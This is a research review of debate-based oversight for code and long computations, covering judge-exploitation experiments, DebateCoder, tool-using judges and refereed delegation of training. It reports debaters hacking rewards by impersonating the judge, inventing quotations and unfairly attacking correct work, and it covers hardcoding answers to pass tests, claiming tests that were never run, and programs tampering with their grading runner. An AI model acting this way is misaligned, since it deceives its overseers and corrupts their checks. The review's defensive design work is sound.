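Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, so the more important question is what happens when models adapt to the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this cheaply by selecting among many answers instead of training a model. For each question, it collected 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each one with a single token, so it could not trace the code, let alone run it. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew *n* solutions at random from the *N* available and submitted the one the judge liked best. The solution ranked *r* from the bottom is chosen with probability

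(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

The first term is the chance that no solution in the draw ranks higher, and the second is the chance that all rank lower. With 50 solutions and a draw of ten, the judge's top-ranked solution has about an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% in a draw of one. A larger draw therefore simulates a proposer that has adapted more closely to the judge.

On ten LiveCodeBench programming problems, choosing from more candidate programs made the judge more confident in the chosen programs but made those programs less likely to be correct. When the judge also saw a critique, choosing from more candidates improved accuracy, and a rebuttal from the proposer improved it further. Choosing the critiques that damaged the proposer most made no clear difference, perhaps partly because the models had no private reasoning. Critics often listed and withdrew several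 supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust them.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained debaters by reinforcement learning, using mathematics problems instead of code. In the prompts, they told the proposer not to generate code and told the critic that it had no tools and could not execute code. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both roles, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes it won, *r*, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, not to compute rewards.

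Without a critic, the proposer soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its solutions got worse. It began adding comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained closely related to the truth for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy did not collapse after peaking.

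Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the difference. The more useful result is that accuracy lasted as training continued, because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop.

This result depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on nearly every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will normally end with the debaters exploiting the judge unless something restricts them. However, a word limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

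The critic's instructions had little influence once training began. Its prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" and included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but its reward fell whenever the judge accepted one. It often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. Some of its objections identified steps the proposer had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number should be real or complex. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning, the critic routinely invented quotations from the proposer's solution. In that setting, a rebuttal round helped the judge.

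Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent project on easier mathematics problems, in which the critic did exploit the judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, for example by calling a correct answer incomplete or insufficient as a proof. In a version with more turns, it first described the solution as apparently correct, then attacked it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the proposer's accuracy kept rising, perhaps because a correct solution was still more likely to be accepted than a wrong one.

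It is hard to say why the judge held up better in one project than in the other, because the two projects used different models, judges and problems, and the concurrent one reported only a single run of each type. Having the last word can't fully explain the difference, because the critic also spoke last in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Both projects rewarded the critic for a rejection whether or not the solution was wrong, so a better proposer doesn't prove that the critic is honest or the judge reliable. Anyone who wants to use the judge's verdicts after training has to measure their accuracy separately.

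### What running the code would change

None of these experiments let the judge see a program run, so the effect of execution can only be inferred. In the New York University pilots, the question was what a function returns for one input. A single run would have answered it, leaving nothing to debate and making the falsified traces useless.

Running the code would also have exposed the imaginary fault in the two-teams program and the forgotten counter, because both disputes were about what the program did and each problem supplied an example with a known answer. The tree problem also needs a short checking program. The disputed program prints "Yes" and a tree, and the checker could add up the subtree sizes and find that they come to 5 instead of 3, so the judge would not need to know the bound of 2*n* − 1. But if a program wrongly printed "No", there would be no tree to check, and someone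 would have to know that a suitable tree exists.

In the two-proposer debates in February, seeing both programs fail when run would have undermined the assumption that one debater must be right. Running the programs would not have corrected BigCodeBench's faulty tests. It also would not help much if the judge still tried only the inputs the debaters supplied. The judge would then see real passes instead of imagined ones, and might accept a faulty program with even more confidence.

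The trained critics worked on mathematics, so the comparison with code is looser. A judge who required a failing input could ignore a long critique, an insult or a complaint that a program is "incomplete". Software can detect invented quotations without running the program, by searching the proposer's answer for the quoted words. But a critic rewarded for every failing run, as these critics were for every rejection, could still earn rewards by exploiting unclear descriptions and faulty tests. The quibble about real and complex numbers, for example, would become a test case that the program fails.

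## Debates in which each side's tests are run

If a critic is rewarded for every failing run, the debate needs rules about which failures count. In a 2024 talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues described an imaginary debate that needs very few. One AI system, the proposer, claims it can reverse the hash function that Bitcoin relies on, which turns data into a short string and should be practically impossible to undo. The other system, the critic, says it can't, and they exchange technical claims that few judges could follow. The critic then supplies a file of inputs and predicts that the proposer's program will fail on at least one of them or take more than an hour. The proposer hands over its program, which doesn't work, and the critic wins.

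The judge can settle this dispute without understanding either argument, because anyone can check a supposed answer by hashing it. In most disputes about code, the expected output is harder to establish, and the two sides may disagree about which inputs are fair.

### A protocol for contesting a program

The steps below combine features of several published systems, though none seems to include all of them. As an example, suppose an online shop wants a function that turns a product's average rating, from 1 to 5, into the nearest whole number of stars. The proposer offers this:

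```
def stars(average):
    return round(average)
```

1. The proposer submits the program and claims that it meets the specification for every permitted input. It also names the environment, including the version of Python and any time limit. The runner keeps a copy of the program that neither side can change.
2. The critic submits a test, consisting of an input, the output it expects and a reason for expecting it. Here it submits 2.5, expects 3, and cites the shop's help page, which says that halves round up.
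3. A validator checks that the specification permits the input. It accepts 2.5, which lies between 1 and 5.
4. The runner executes the stored program on the input in a fresh copy of the agreed environment.
5. The runner sends the judge and both sides a record of the output, any error message and the time taken. In this case the output is 2, because Python 3 rounds a number exactly halfway between two whole numbers to the even one.
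6. The proposer either concedes or objects to the test. It may argue that the input is not allowed, that the expected output is wrong, or that the environment is at fault. The critic may answer once.
7. The judge upholds or rejects the test. If the judge upholds it, the proposer loses. Otherwise the critic may submit another, up to an agreed limit.

The proposer has to commit to a program before seeing the test, since it could otherwise store the right answer in the program. In the Bitcoin example, the proposer handed over its code only after receiving the inputs, but this gave it no advantage because it couldn't work out the answers. The critic has to state the expected output before the run, so that it can't see the actual output first and then look for a reason to call it wrong.

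The proposer can't plausibly argue that 2.5 is not allowed. If the critic had tried 0, for a product that nobody has rated, the proposer could object and the validator would normally agree. But validators make mistakes too. *CodeHacker* describes a system that attacks its own validator before it attacks any other program. It submits inputs that break the rules to see whether the validator wrongly accepts them, an error that would expose correct programs to unfair tests in a debate. It also submits legal inputs to see whether the validator wrongly rejects them, which would protect faulty programs from fair tests.

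The objection that the expected output is wrong is much stronger here, because the specification asks for the nearest whole number, and 2 and 3 are equally near to 2.5. The judge has to read the help page and decide whether it is part of the specification.

The proposer might also argue that the test ran in the wrong environment. Python 2, which some old systems still use, rounds 2.5 up to 3. If the shop's website runs on Python 2, the program does what the critic says it should, and the runner used the wrong version. The runner can confirm that the two versions give different outputs, but only the judge can decide which version the shop meant. Naming the version at the start prevents most such arguments.

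### How DebateCoder works

Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *DebateCoder*, describe what is probably the closest published system to this protocol. Two models write programs for the same contest problem and try to break each other's, and a Python runner executes the tests. In the main experiments, the models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. No judge takes part. The system has five stages:

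1. Each model writes a program from the problem description.
2. The runner tries each program on the sample tests in the description, which include the expected outputs. Each model looks at its own failures and revises its program.
3. Each model compares the other's program with its own, lists the weaknesses it sees and writes one input to expose them. The runner tries this input on the author's own program, and the author has to correct the input if the program reports an error.
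4. The runner executes the programs on the new inputs and stores the results with those from earlier rounds.
5. Each model sees both programs and both outputs, tries to explain any difference, and revises its own program.

The last three stages can repeat for up to ten rounds.

The tests in stage 3 contain no expected output, so a difference between the programs' outputs doesn't show which program is wrong. Each model has to determine by reading whether its own program is at fault. Since both models revise their programs after seeing the difference, a correct program may get worse.

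Running an input on its author's program is also a weak check of whether the input is legal. Contest programs seldom validate their inputs, so many will process an illegal one without reporting an error. And if a bug makes the author's program crash on a legal input, the author has to replace what might have been an excellent test.

Both models receive the same prompts, which describe the other's program as "imperfect" and tell each model to write a test that will make it fail. Neither model can answer that the other's program looks correct, an option the critic had in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. This makes some sense for a system meant to improve programs, but a judge would learn nothing from an accusation that the critic has to make every time.

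Chen and colleagues use the benchmark's own tests to decide when to stop a debate. They split these tests into two halves, using the first to check progress after each round and the second to compute the final score. The system keeps revised programs if they do better on the first half. It stops when both programs pass all the tests in that half, or when repeated revisions make the programs worse. On average, debates lasted about two rounds on easier problems and one and a half on the hardest. Every debate therefore relies on trusted expected outputs, even though the tests the models write have none. Someone with a new problem and no tests would need another way to decide which revisions to keep.

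### What DebateCoder achieved

The table shows the percentage of problems on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final program passed all the tests in the second half. CodeContests, like APPS, is a collection of programming problems.

| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests, basic | CodeContests, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 45.0 | 42.0 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 25.8 |
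| Text-only debate with a moderator | 50.0 | 45.0 | 36.0 | 39.1 | 31.9 |
| Self-play | 57.0 | 54.0 | 35.0 | 38.8 | 38.7 |
| LDB | 54.0 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 53.2 | 44.2 |
| DebateCoder | 57.0 | 55.0 | 41.0 | 56.2 | 46.9 |

On the basic CodeContests problems, DebateCoder raised the success rate from 37.5% to 56.2%, while debate without running code reached 39.1%. The best single-model method, LDB, in which a model debugs its own program by following its execution step by step, reached 53.2%. That is about three problems fewer than DebateCoder, out of just over 100. Each figure is the best of several runs, and it is unclear whether the other methods could use half of the benchmark's tests to choose between versions. Most of the advantage over text-only debate may therefore come from running code, with or without an opponent.

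The results for each round support the same conclusion, at least for Claude, the stronger model. On the introductory APPS problems, Claude's first drafts passed 64.6% of the scoring tests on average. Its average rose to 72.6% after it saw the sample test results, 78.2% after one round of debate and 79.3% after six. More than half of the improvement came before the models had exchanged any tests. GPT-4o-mini rose from 57.7% to 62.5% after the sample tests and to 71.1% after one round of debate, so it gained more from its opponent than Claude did. But it could read Claude's program during that round and may have copied parts of it.

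Chen and colleagues also changed one part of the system at a time. The programs got worse when models criticised each other in words instead of writing tests, and when a third model decided which program was better. They also got worse when Claude debated a copy of itself instead of GPT-4o-mini, even though GPT-4o-mini is the weaker programmer. Chen and colleagues think this is because different models know different things, which fits the earlier concern that copies of one model tend to misread a task in the same way.

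One example shows what running the programs can add to a debate. In the problem, a player repeatedly removes a number from either end of a row and writes it down. The numbers written down must keep increasing, and the task is to write down as many as possible. In the text-only debate, the models argued about which of two methods was faster, and the moderator chose the faster one. They missed the main error, which was in how the program handled its input. In DebateCoder, one model submitted the row 2, 1, 1, 2, from which the player can write down only one number. After seeing the programs' results, the other model noticed that its own program mishandled repeated numbers. Its revised program was better and passed most of the tests, but was evidently still not correct.

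These experiments measure whether models write better programs when they exchange tests, not whether a weak judge gets better at telling a correct program from a faulty one, which is what debate is supposed to achieve. A judge could benefit even if neither program improved, since a failing run can show that both are wrong.

*AdverMCTS* (2026) also has an attacking model supply inputs without expected outputs, but it reintroduces a kind of judge. A runner executes several programs on each input, and if their outputs differ, another model reads the problem and its sample tests and decides which output is correct. The runner can reliably show that the programs disagree, but identifying the correct output still depends on a model's interpretation of the problem.

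The debaters in *Tool-MAD* (2026) check factual claims by searching documents and the web, and do not execute code. *Adaptive Confidence Gating in Multi-Agent Collaboration for Efficient and Optimized Code Generation* (2026) describes a separate system that is also called DebateCoder, and again measures how well models write programs. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares how judges do on the same debates with and without the results of running the code, and the closest evidence comes from judges that work alone.

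### Judges that can run code

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a judge that needs to run code. A user asked for a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 uses of the letter O. One reply had 58 Os and met both conditions. The other had 60 but included some lower-case words. A judge without tools counted 23 and 20, then preferred the second reply, saying it contained more. A judge that could run Python counted both correctly and chose the first.

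Judging programs is harder than counting letters because the judge has to decide what to run. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave model judges 310 pairs of programs for hard APPS problems, each with a correct solution from the collection and a faulty one by GPT-4. With tools, a model first wrote and ran tests of each program in OpenAI's code interpreter, then passed its conclusions to the judge. One widely used judge chose the correct program 38% of the time without tools and 72% with them. A judge based on the older GPT-3.5 improved from 31% to 71%.

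These large gains probably overstate what execution adds to a careful judge. The judges without tools did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so something was misleading them. Findeis and colleagues suggest that these judges preferred GPT-4's style, and running the code removes that bias because style doesn't affect the output. The version with tools also used different prompts and extra model calls. The researchers reused the same tool runs for different judges, so the scores of 71% and 72% are not independent.

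On simple programming problems, tools made the judges up to 9% worse. GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97% of the time, so they had little to gain. Findeis and colleagues think the code interpreter also introduced some errors. Results on mathematics were mixed, and on a set of hard arithmetic problems one judge without tools did better than every version with tools.

Smaller models can also do worse when they can run code. On CodeJudgeBench, where a judge chooses between two programs, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 54.9% with code execution. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy barely changed, from 66.5% to 66.3%. Most of the code that Qwen3-8B wrote ran without errors, so it more likely ran the wrong things or misread the results.

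Xu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model by reinforcement learning to use the runner. The judge can write and run code up to three times before giving a verdict, and its reward is

*R* = *C* × (0.1 + 0.9*T*),

where *C* is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. *T* is 1 if the judge's code runs without errors, stays within the limit of three runs and follows the required format, and is 0 otherwise. A judge that reaches the right verdict after its code crashes therefore gets only 0.1. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, the judge gets full marks only if it doesn't run code at all, which should teach it not to run code when there is nothing to compute.

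The trained model's accuracy on CodeJudgeBench was 69.3%. Xu and colleagues also trained judges on the same data without code execution, and these did worse on reasoning tasks and tasks with precise instructions, though slightly better on conversation and safety. This is good evidence that a runner helps a judge that has learned to use it. However, a model four times as large that only read the programs scored 76.3% on the same benchmark, so a runner doesn't fully make up for a weaker judge. Also, if the verdict is right, code that runs without errors but prints something useless gets the same reward as a decisive test.

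All of these judges are now old. The leading models of 2026 are far better at finding inputs that break programs, and would probably make better use of a runner. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists several judges with such tools, including CodeVisionary, which can run code and unit tests and take screenshots of the result.

### When the judge can order a few checks

A judge in a debate might have time for only one or two runs of its own. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports an experiment, without code, in which a few checks were worse than none. The debates were about three fictional worlds, each described on a page that the debaters could read but the judge could not. One debater defended the correct answer to a question and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge could then ask another model, the checker, whether the description supported particular statements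 from the debate. The table shows how often the judge chose the wrong answer.

| Checks allowed | Larger judge wrong | Smaller judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

The debaters and the larger judge each had 70 billion parameters, and the smaller judge had 8 billion. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which comes from 39. There were no errors in those 39 debates, but the true error rate could still be as high as 7%, so the experiment can't show that 20 checks are better than none.

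For the larger judge, about 60% of the new errors began with a wrong answer from the checker. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said that the government had paid, but not whether it had disputed the penalty. The checker should have said that the text didn't address this, but it answered "no", which made the honest debater look like a liar. In about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors, the judge chose to check a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and trusted that debater more once the checker had confirmed it.

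Both mistakes could easily happen with code. If the judge runs a correct program with the wrong version of a library, the failure will look like proof against the proposer. Or a proposer might correctly say that `stars` returns 4 for an average of 4.2, and the judge might run it, see a 4 and believe the rest of the proposer's case, even though the result doesn't show what happens at 2.5. A reliable runner would prevent many of the checker's mistakes, since a program's output is less open to interpretation than a page of history, but it would not prevent a judge from running an irrelevant test.

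Letting the judge order runs can still help. In the tree problem described earlier, the judge found the fault by choosing an input that neither debater had proposed. A sensible compromise is to require the judge to write down, before each run, which disputed claim the run tests and which output would count against that claim. The debaters could then object to irrelevant tests before the judge sees the results.

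### Who writes the tests, and who pays

The systems in this section give these jobs to different models:

| System | Writes the input | Supplies the expected output | Sees the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebateCoder | The opposing model | Nobody | Both models |
| AdverMCTS | An attacking model | Another model, after the run | That other model |
| Findeis and colleagues' judge | A model with a code interpreter | The same model | That model, which gives the judge its conclusion |
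| Xu and colleagues' judge | The judge | The judge | The judge |

The critic has the strongest reason to find a fault, so it makes sense for it to write most of the tests. It also has a reason to submit unfair ones. Suppose the judge wrongly upholds only 1% of unfair tests. If the judge's errors are independent, a critic who submits 100 unfair tests against a correct program will have at least one upheld with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If a single upheld test decides the debate, allowing unlimited tests would make the judge's verdicts nearly worthless.

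A limit on the number of tests solves part of this problem. Penalizing critics for each test the judge rejects would also discourage unfair tests, and penalizing proposers for baseless objections would discourage those. But penalties can deter honest critics too. A critic who thinks a strange input has a 30% chance of exposing a fault ought to try it if the fault would be serious, but may not if it would be penalized the other 70% of the time. It is probably better to penalize tests that break the rules, such as those with illegal inputs, than fair tests that the program passes.

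Running the tests also costs money. *MCTS-Judge* (2025) cites the cost of handwritten tests and isolated environments as a reason to judge code without executing it. A contest program costs almost nothing to run, so the main expense is the models' reading and writing, but setting up a working copy of a large company's software may cost more than the whole debate. The side that makes a claim could reasonably supply an environment where others can test it.

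The designer must also choose whether to give the judge the full output or a summary. A full log may run to thousands of lines, and a weak judge may overlook the one that matters. Xu and colleagues therefore kept only the last line of an error message. In the experiment by Findeis and colleagues, the judge saw only the code interpreter's conclusion, so it couldn't notice if a test had the wrong expected output. A debater's summary is even worse, because it may be slanted to help that debater win. The runner could instead store the full log and send the judge a short record in a fixed format, with the input, the expected and actual outputs, any error and the time taken. Debaters could quote from the log, and software could mark genuine quotations, as in the story experiment by Michael and colleagues.

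### Invented results

A model can write that it ran a test when it didn't. *ToolFailBench* (2026) checks for this by giving models tools designed to return unexpected values. For example, a tool might report a share price different from the one a model remembers from training. If the answer contains the remembered price, the model has ignored the tool. The benchmark has separate categories for models that never call the tool, models that ignore the result and models that make up data the tool did not return. Only the log of actual calls counts as evidence that a model used a tool, even if the answer contains text that looks like a tool's output.

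The same rule would work in a debate, where the judge should accept a result as the output of a run only if it comes from the runner, and treat everything else as argument. Kenton and colleagues could use an even simpler rule in their mathematics debates, because the judge's instructions said that nobody had access to tools. A judge who remembers this can ignore any claim to have run something.

A report can mislead even if it contains no invented output. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* describes model judges that read complete records of how AI agents wrote engineering programs. Their instructions require them to distinguish tests an agent planned from tests it ran, and the agent's own checks from the independent evaluation. An agent may write "I will verify this against the known solution" and then run out of time. A judge that skims the record could mistake that sentence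 for a completed check.

### Code fitted to the tests

A program can also pass a real run for the wrong reason. If the proposer sees the critic's test before submitting its final program, it might submit this:

```
def stars(average):
    if average == 2.5:
        return 3
    return round(average)
```

The function now passes the test because it stores that one answer, but it still returns 4 for 4.5, when the help page requires 5. This is why the protocol doesn't allow changes to the program after the debate starts. A proposer who wants to repair its program should have to concede the test and make a new claim, which the critic can attack with new inputs.

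DebateCoder lets the models revise their programs after every round, so it needs hidden tests to show whether they have corrected the underlying fault or only made the failing example pass. Chen and colleagues reserve half of the benchmark for scoring, which serves this purpose. The protection is incomplete because the visible half still influences which version the system keeps, and both halves come from the same collection. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* warns that benchmarks often have only a few rather similar tests, which miss subtle faults and produce misleading rewards when developers use them for training.

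Faulty programs pass many tests even without any fitting. In DebateCoder, Claude's final programs for the interview-level APPS problems passed 77.4% of the scoring tests on average, but only 55% of the programs passed them all. The other 45% must have passed about half of their tests on average ((77.4 − 55) / 45). A judge who saw one randomly chosen test would miss the fault in such a program about half the time.

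Reading the program can catch problems that the tests miss. Scale Labs has an agent explore a project and write a checklist for grading changes to it, part of which covers shortcuts such as hardcoding (writing particular answers into the program). The special case for 2.5 is easy to spot, but a program can legitimately treat some inputs differently, as the Gregorian rule does for century years. So the judge should ask whether the special case follows from the specification or only from the test.

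### Tampering with the runner

The most serious threat is a program that interferes with its own grading. It might alter a test, read the expected output or change the result the runner reports. The tests would still have run, but the judge would learn nothing from them about whether the program works.

The main defence is to give the program as little access as possible. It should receive only the input and run in an isolated copy of the environment without a network connection. The expected output should stay outside that copy, and separate software should compare it with the program's output after the program stops. The runner should start each test from a fresh copy so that nothing left by one run can affect the next.

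The critic's test needs the same treatment, because a test is often a program too and could make correct code fail, for example by changing a setting before calling the proposer's function. It is safer to run the critic's generator separately and pass only the input it prints to the proposer's program. This is straightforward for contest problems, where the input is plain text. A test of a whole website may have to create users and fill a database first, so the judge or a trusted model would have to inspect that setup as well.

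It is hard to know how well such defences work, because a successful attempt to get past them would leave a normal-looking record. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that OpenAI's coding model is learning to game or avoid its reviewer's checks, but they say there is no clean way to measure this directly.

Repeating a run on a second machine that someone else controls would expose tampering that affected only the first. It would also reveal results that vary by chance or depend on one computer's settings. Repeating a contest program takes a few seconds, but if a simulation or training run takes several weeks, the judge may not have the resources to repeat it even once.

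## Settling disputes about long computations

A judge who can't repeat a long computation can still settle a dispute about it if two parties have each run it and kept records. Computer scientists call this method refereed delegation. A client with a weak computer asks several servers to run the same program on the same input. If their answers differ, a referee, who may be the client, questions them until the dispute is narrowed to one step, then carries out that step. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) shows how to do this for any program that runs in a feasible amount of time. An earlier version is *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011).

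### Finding the disputed step

The method needs a deterministic program, meaning one whose current state determines its next state. The state is everything the program has in memory, including its place in the code. If two servers run the program from the same starting state and get different answers, then at some step they go from the same state to different ones. At least one of them carried out that step wrongly.

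The referee can find such a step by binary search, as van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2014), in *VerSum*, explain. It asks both servers for their state after half of the steps. If the states match, the referee searches the second half, and otherwise the first. Suppose a program takes 1,048,576 steps and one server makes a mistake at step 700,001:

| Round | States compared after step | Result | Steps left to search |
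|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Same | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | Different | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Same | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | Different | 65,536 |
| 5 | 688,128 | Same | 32,768 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 700,001 | Different | 1 |

Each round halves the number of steps, and 1,048,576 is 2^20, so 20 rounds leave a single step. A program with a trillion steps would need 40 rounds. A dishonest server might return to the correct states after its mistake and depart from them again later, so the search may not find the first divergence. But it always ends at a step where the servers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it, which is enough for the referee to settle the dispute.

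A state may fill many gigabytes, so the servers send only a short hash of it. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two states with the same hash, so sending the hash commits a server to one state. Without this commitment, a cheating server could wait to see which half the referee was searching and then change its account to make the mistake seem to be elsewhere. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, so two servers would send only 1,280 bytes of hashes in the 20 rounds.

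To carry out the last step, the referee needs only the parts of memory that the step uses, not the whole state. The servers hash their memory as a Merkle tree. They hash each block of memory, then hash the results in pairs, repeating until one hash is left at the top. If the memory has 1,048,576 blocks, a server can prove that a block is part of the memory by sending the block and 20 hashes. The referee checks these, carries out the step and compares the new top hash with the one each server claimed. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype called Quin that did this for ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers.

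A step can also be larger than a single machine instruction. In VerSum, which runs computations over public logs such as Bitcoin's list of transactions, each step is the start or end of a function call. A VerSum server kept about 365 GB of records for 14 GB of Bitcoin input data.

### What the referee can guarantee

The client gets the right answer if at least one server is honest, even if all the others conspire. This is because the honest server wins each of its disputes in turn. A vote has a much stronger requirement, since two dishonest servers would outvote one honest one.

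If every server is dishonest, the client can end up with a wrong answer. There is no dispute to settle if they all give the same wrong answer, and if their wrong answers differ, the referee eliminates all but one and accepts the one that remains. Honest servers that share a fault, such as a defective model of processor, could fail in the same way. The client therefore needs some reason to think the servers are independent before it trusts an undisputed answer.

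Running everything twice also takes a lot of computation, and some blockchain systems avoid it when nobody objects. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how one party posts a result and others have a limited time to dispute it. If someone does, a program on the blockchain decides which party was wrong and penalises it. But if nobody checks the result before the deadline, it becomes final even if it is wrong.

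### Replaying the training of a model

Training a language model suits refereed delegation because few clients could afford to repeat it. A company paid to train a model might stop early or insert a hidden behaviour. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to such work. The client specifies the model, its starting parameters, the training data and the settings, and at least two companies train it. If they return different models, the referee finds the step at which their training runs diverged, then the operation within that step.

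A training step adjusts the model's parameters slightly after processing a batch of data. Hashing the full state after every step would be slow, taking about 15 seconds each time for a model with 8 billion parameters. The trainers therefore save their state only occasionally and rerun part of the training if a dispute arises.

Suppose there are 8,000 steps and each trainer saves its state every 400 steps, which makes 20 saved states. The referee compares the hashes of these states to find the first 400-step interval in which the trainers diverge. The trainers rerun that interval, saving their state every 20 steps, and then rerun the first 20-step interval in which they diverge, saving after every step. This identifies the exact step where they diverge, and each trainer has repeated only 420 of the 8,000 steps, or about 5%. With 100 saved states at each level, the trainers would repeat only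 about 1% of the steps, but saving the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model 100 times takes a few terabytes. Arun and colleagues have the trainers send all the hashes for a level at once, because 100 hashes are so small that the extra rounds of a binary search would only waste time.

A single training step may still be too much for the referee, so the second phase divides it into operators, such as one matrix multiplication. For each operator, the trainers record what it does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The combined hash of these records has to match the one from the first phase, so a trainer can't switch to a different story. The referee then finds the first record on which the trainers differ:

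- If they disagree about which operator comes next or how it connects to others, the referee looks at the client's description of the model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the earlier operator or saved state that supplied it, on which both trainers had already agreed.
- If they agree about everything except the output, the referee runs that one operator.

Running one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses the same kind of search to settle a dispute over a single answer from a large model.

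### Why honest machines disagree

All this assumes that two honest trainers get exactly the same numbers, which ordinary software does not guarantee. Computers store most decimal numbers approximately and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can affect the result. Python gives these answers:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3   # 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)   # 0.6
```

A graphics processor (GPU), the chip that trains most models, splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel. Processors with different numbers of cores split the sum differently and may get slightly different totals. The difference hardly matters to the model, but it changes the hash completely. Two honest trainers would then appear to disagree, and a referee using a third kind of processor might rule against either or both of them.

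Arun and colleagues solve this with RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of every calculation where order matters. For example, each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of many products. RepOps computes different entries in parallel, since they don't affect each other, but adds the terms of each entry one at a time in a fixed order. It also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential and the sine, and draws random numbers reproducibly.

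Fixing the order slows the processor down. The table shows how much longer models took with RepOps than with the usual software. The last row is for fine-tuning, a less demanding form of training, because full training of that model did not fit on the processor.

| Model | Processor | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
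| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% |

Since at least two trainers must do the work, training the smaller model on the A100 takes 2 × 1.67, or about 3.3, times as much compute as training it once normally. The main alternative is a cryptographic proof, which lets a single server show that it ran a program correctly, so the client doesn't need a second, honest server. But producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running the program. Arun and colleagues cite about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with only 125 million parameters.

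The published version of RepOps makes results reproducible only when each trainer uses a single GPU and 32-bit numbers, but developers usually train large models on many GPUs, often with less precise numbers. Arun and colleagues also discuss calculating with more precision than necessary and then rounding, while recording any rounding decision that could go either way. This was somewhat faster, but produced 18 MB of records per training step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

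*TAO* (2025) describes a system that tolerates small differences instead of eliminating them. A challenger can open a dispute only if its result differs from the original by more than a threshold. The two sides again narrow the dispute to one operator, then either a mathematical bound on rounding errors or a committee's vote decides it. The parties can therefore use ordinary hardware and software, but a dishonest party can also make any change small enough to pass as rounding.

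### Choosing between two models

Replaying a model's training may not tell a referee whether that model is more accurate than another. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies how two competing provers could help a weak learner choose between two models. One prover is honest, but the learner doesn't know which. In the paper's example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking one prediction requires an expensive laboratory experiment.

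In the simplest protocol, the learner picks proteins at random and sends the list to both provers. Each prover reports what each model predicts and what the experiments show. If the reports are identical, they are correct, because one comes from an honest prover. If they differ, the learner checks one of the disputed values and believes the prover who was right about it. The learner then picks the model with fewer mistakes. The learner does at most one experiment itself, however long the list is.

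This works well unless both models are very accurate. If one is wrong on 1 input in 10,000 and the other on 2, a few thousand random inputs may include no mistakes by either. The learner only needs inputs on which the models disagree, since any other input counts equally for or against both. These may be too rare to find by random sampling, so Canetti and colleagues designed a way for the provers to supply a random sample of them and for the learner to check that the sample is fair.

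Their main theorem says that for any *ε* > 0, the learner almost always picks a model whose error rate is at most

(1 + *ε*) × the better model's error rate.

The learner consults the true answer once and exchanges (1 + 1/*ε*²) · poly(*d*) bits with the provers, where *d* is the length of an input in bits and poly(*d*) is some polynomial in *d*. With *ε* = 0.1, if the better model is wrong on 1 input in 10,000, the chosen model is wrong on at most 1.1 in 10,000. To do as well with only one prover, the learner would need the true answer for nearly every input. The theorem assumes that all inputs are equally likely and that an answer is either right or wrong. For other distributions and measures of error, the limit on the chosen model's error rises from 1 + *ε* to 3 + *ε* times the better model's error.

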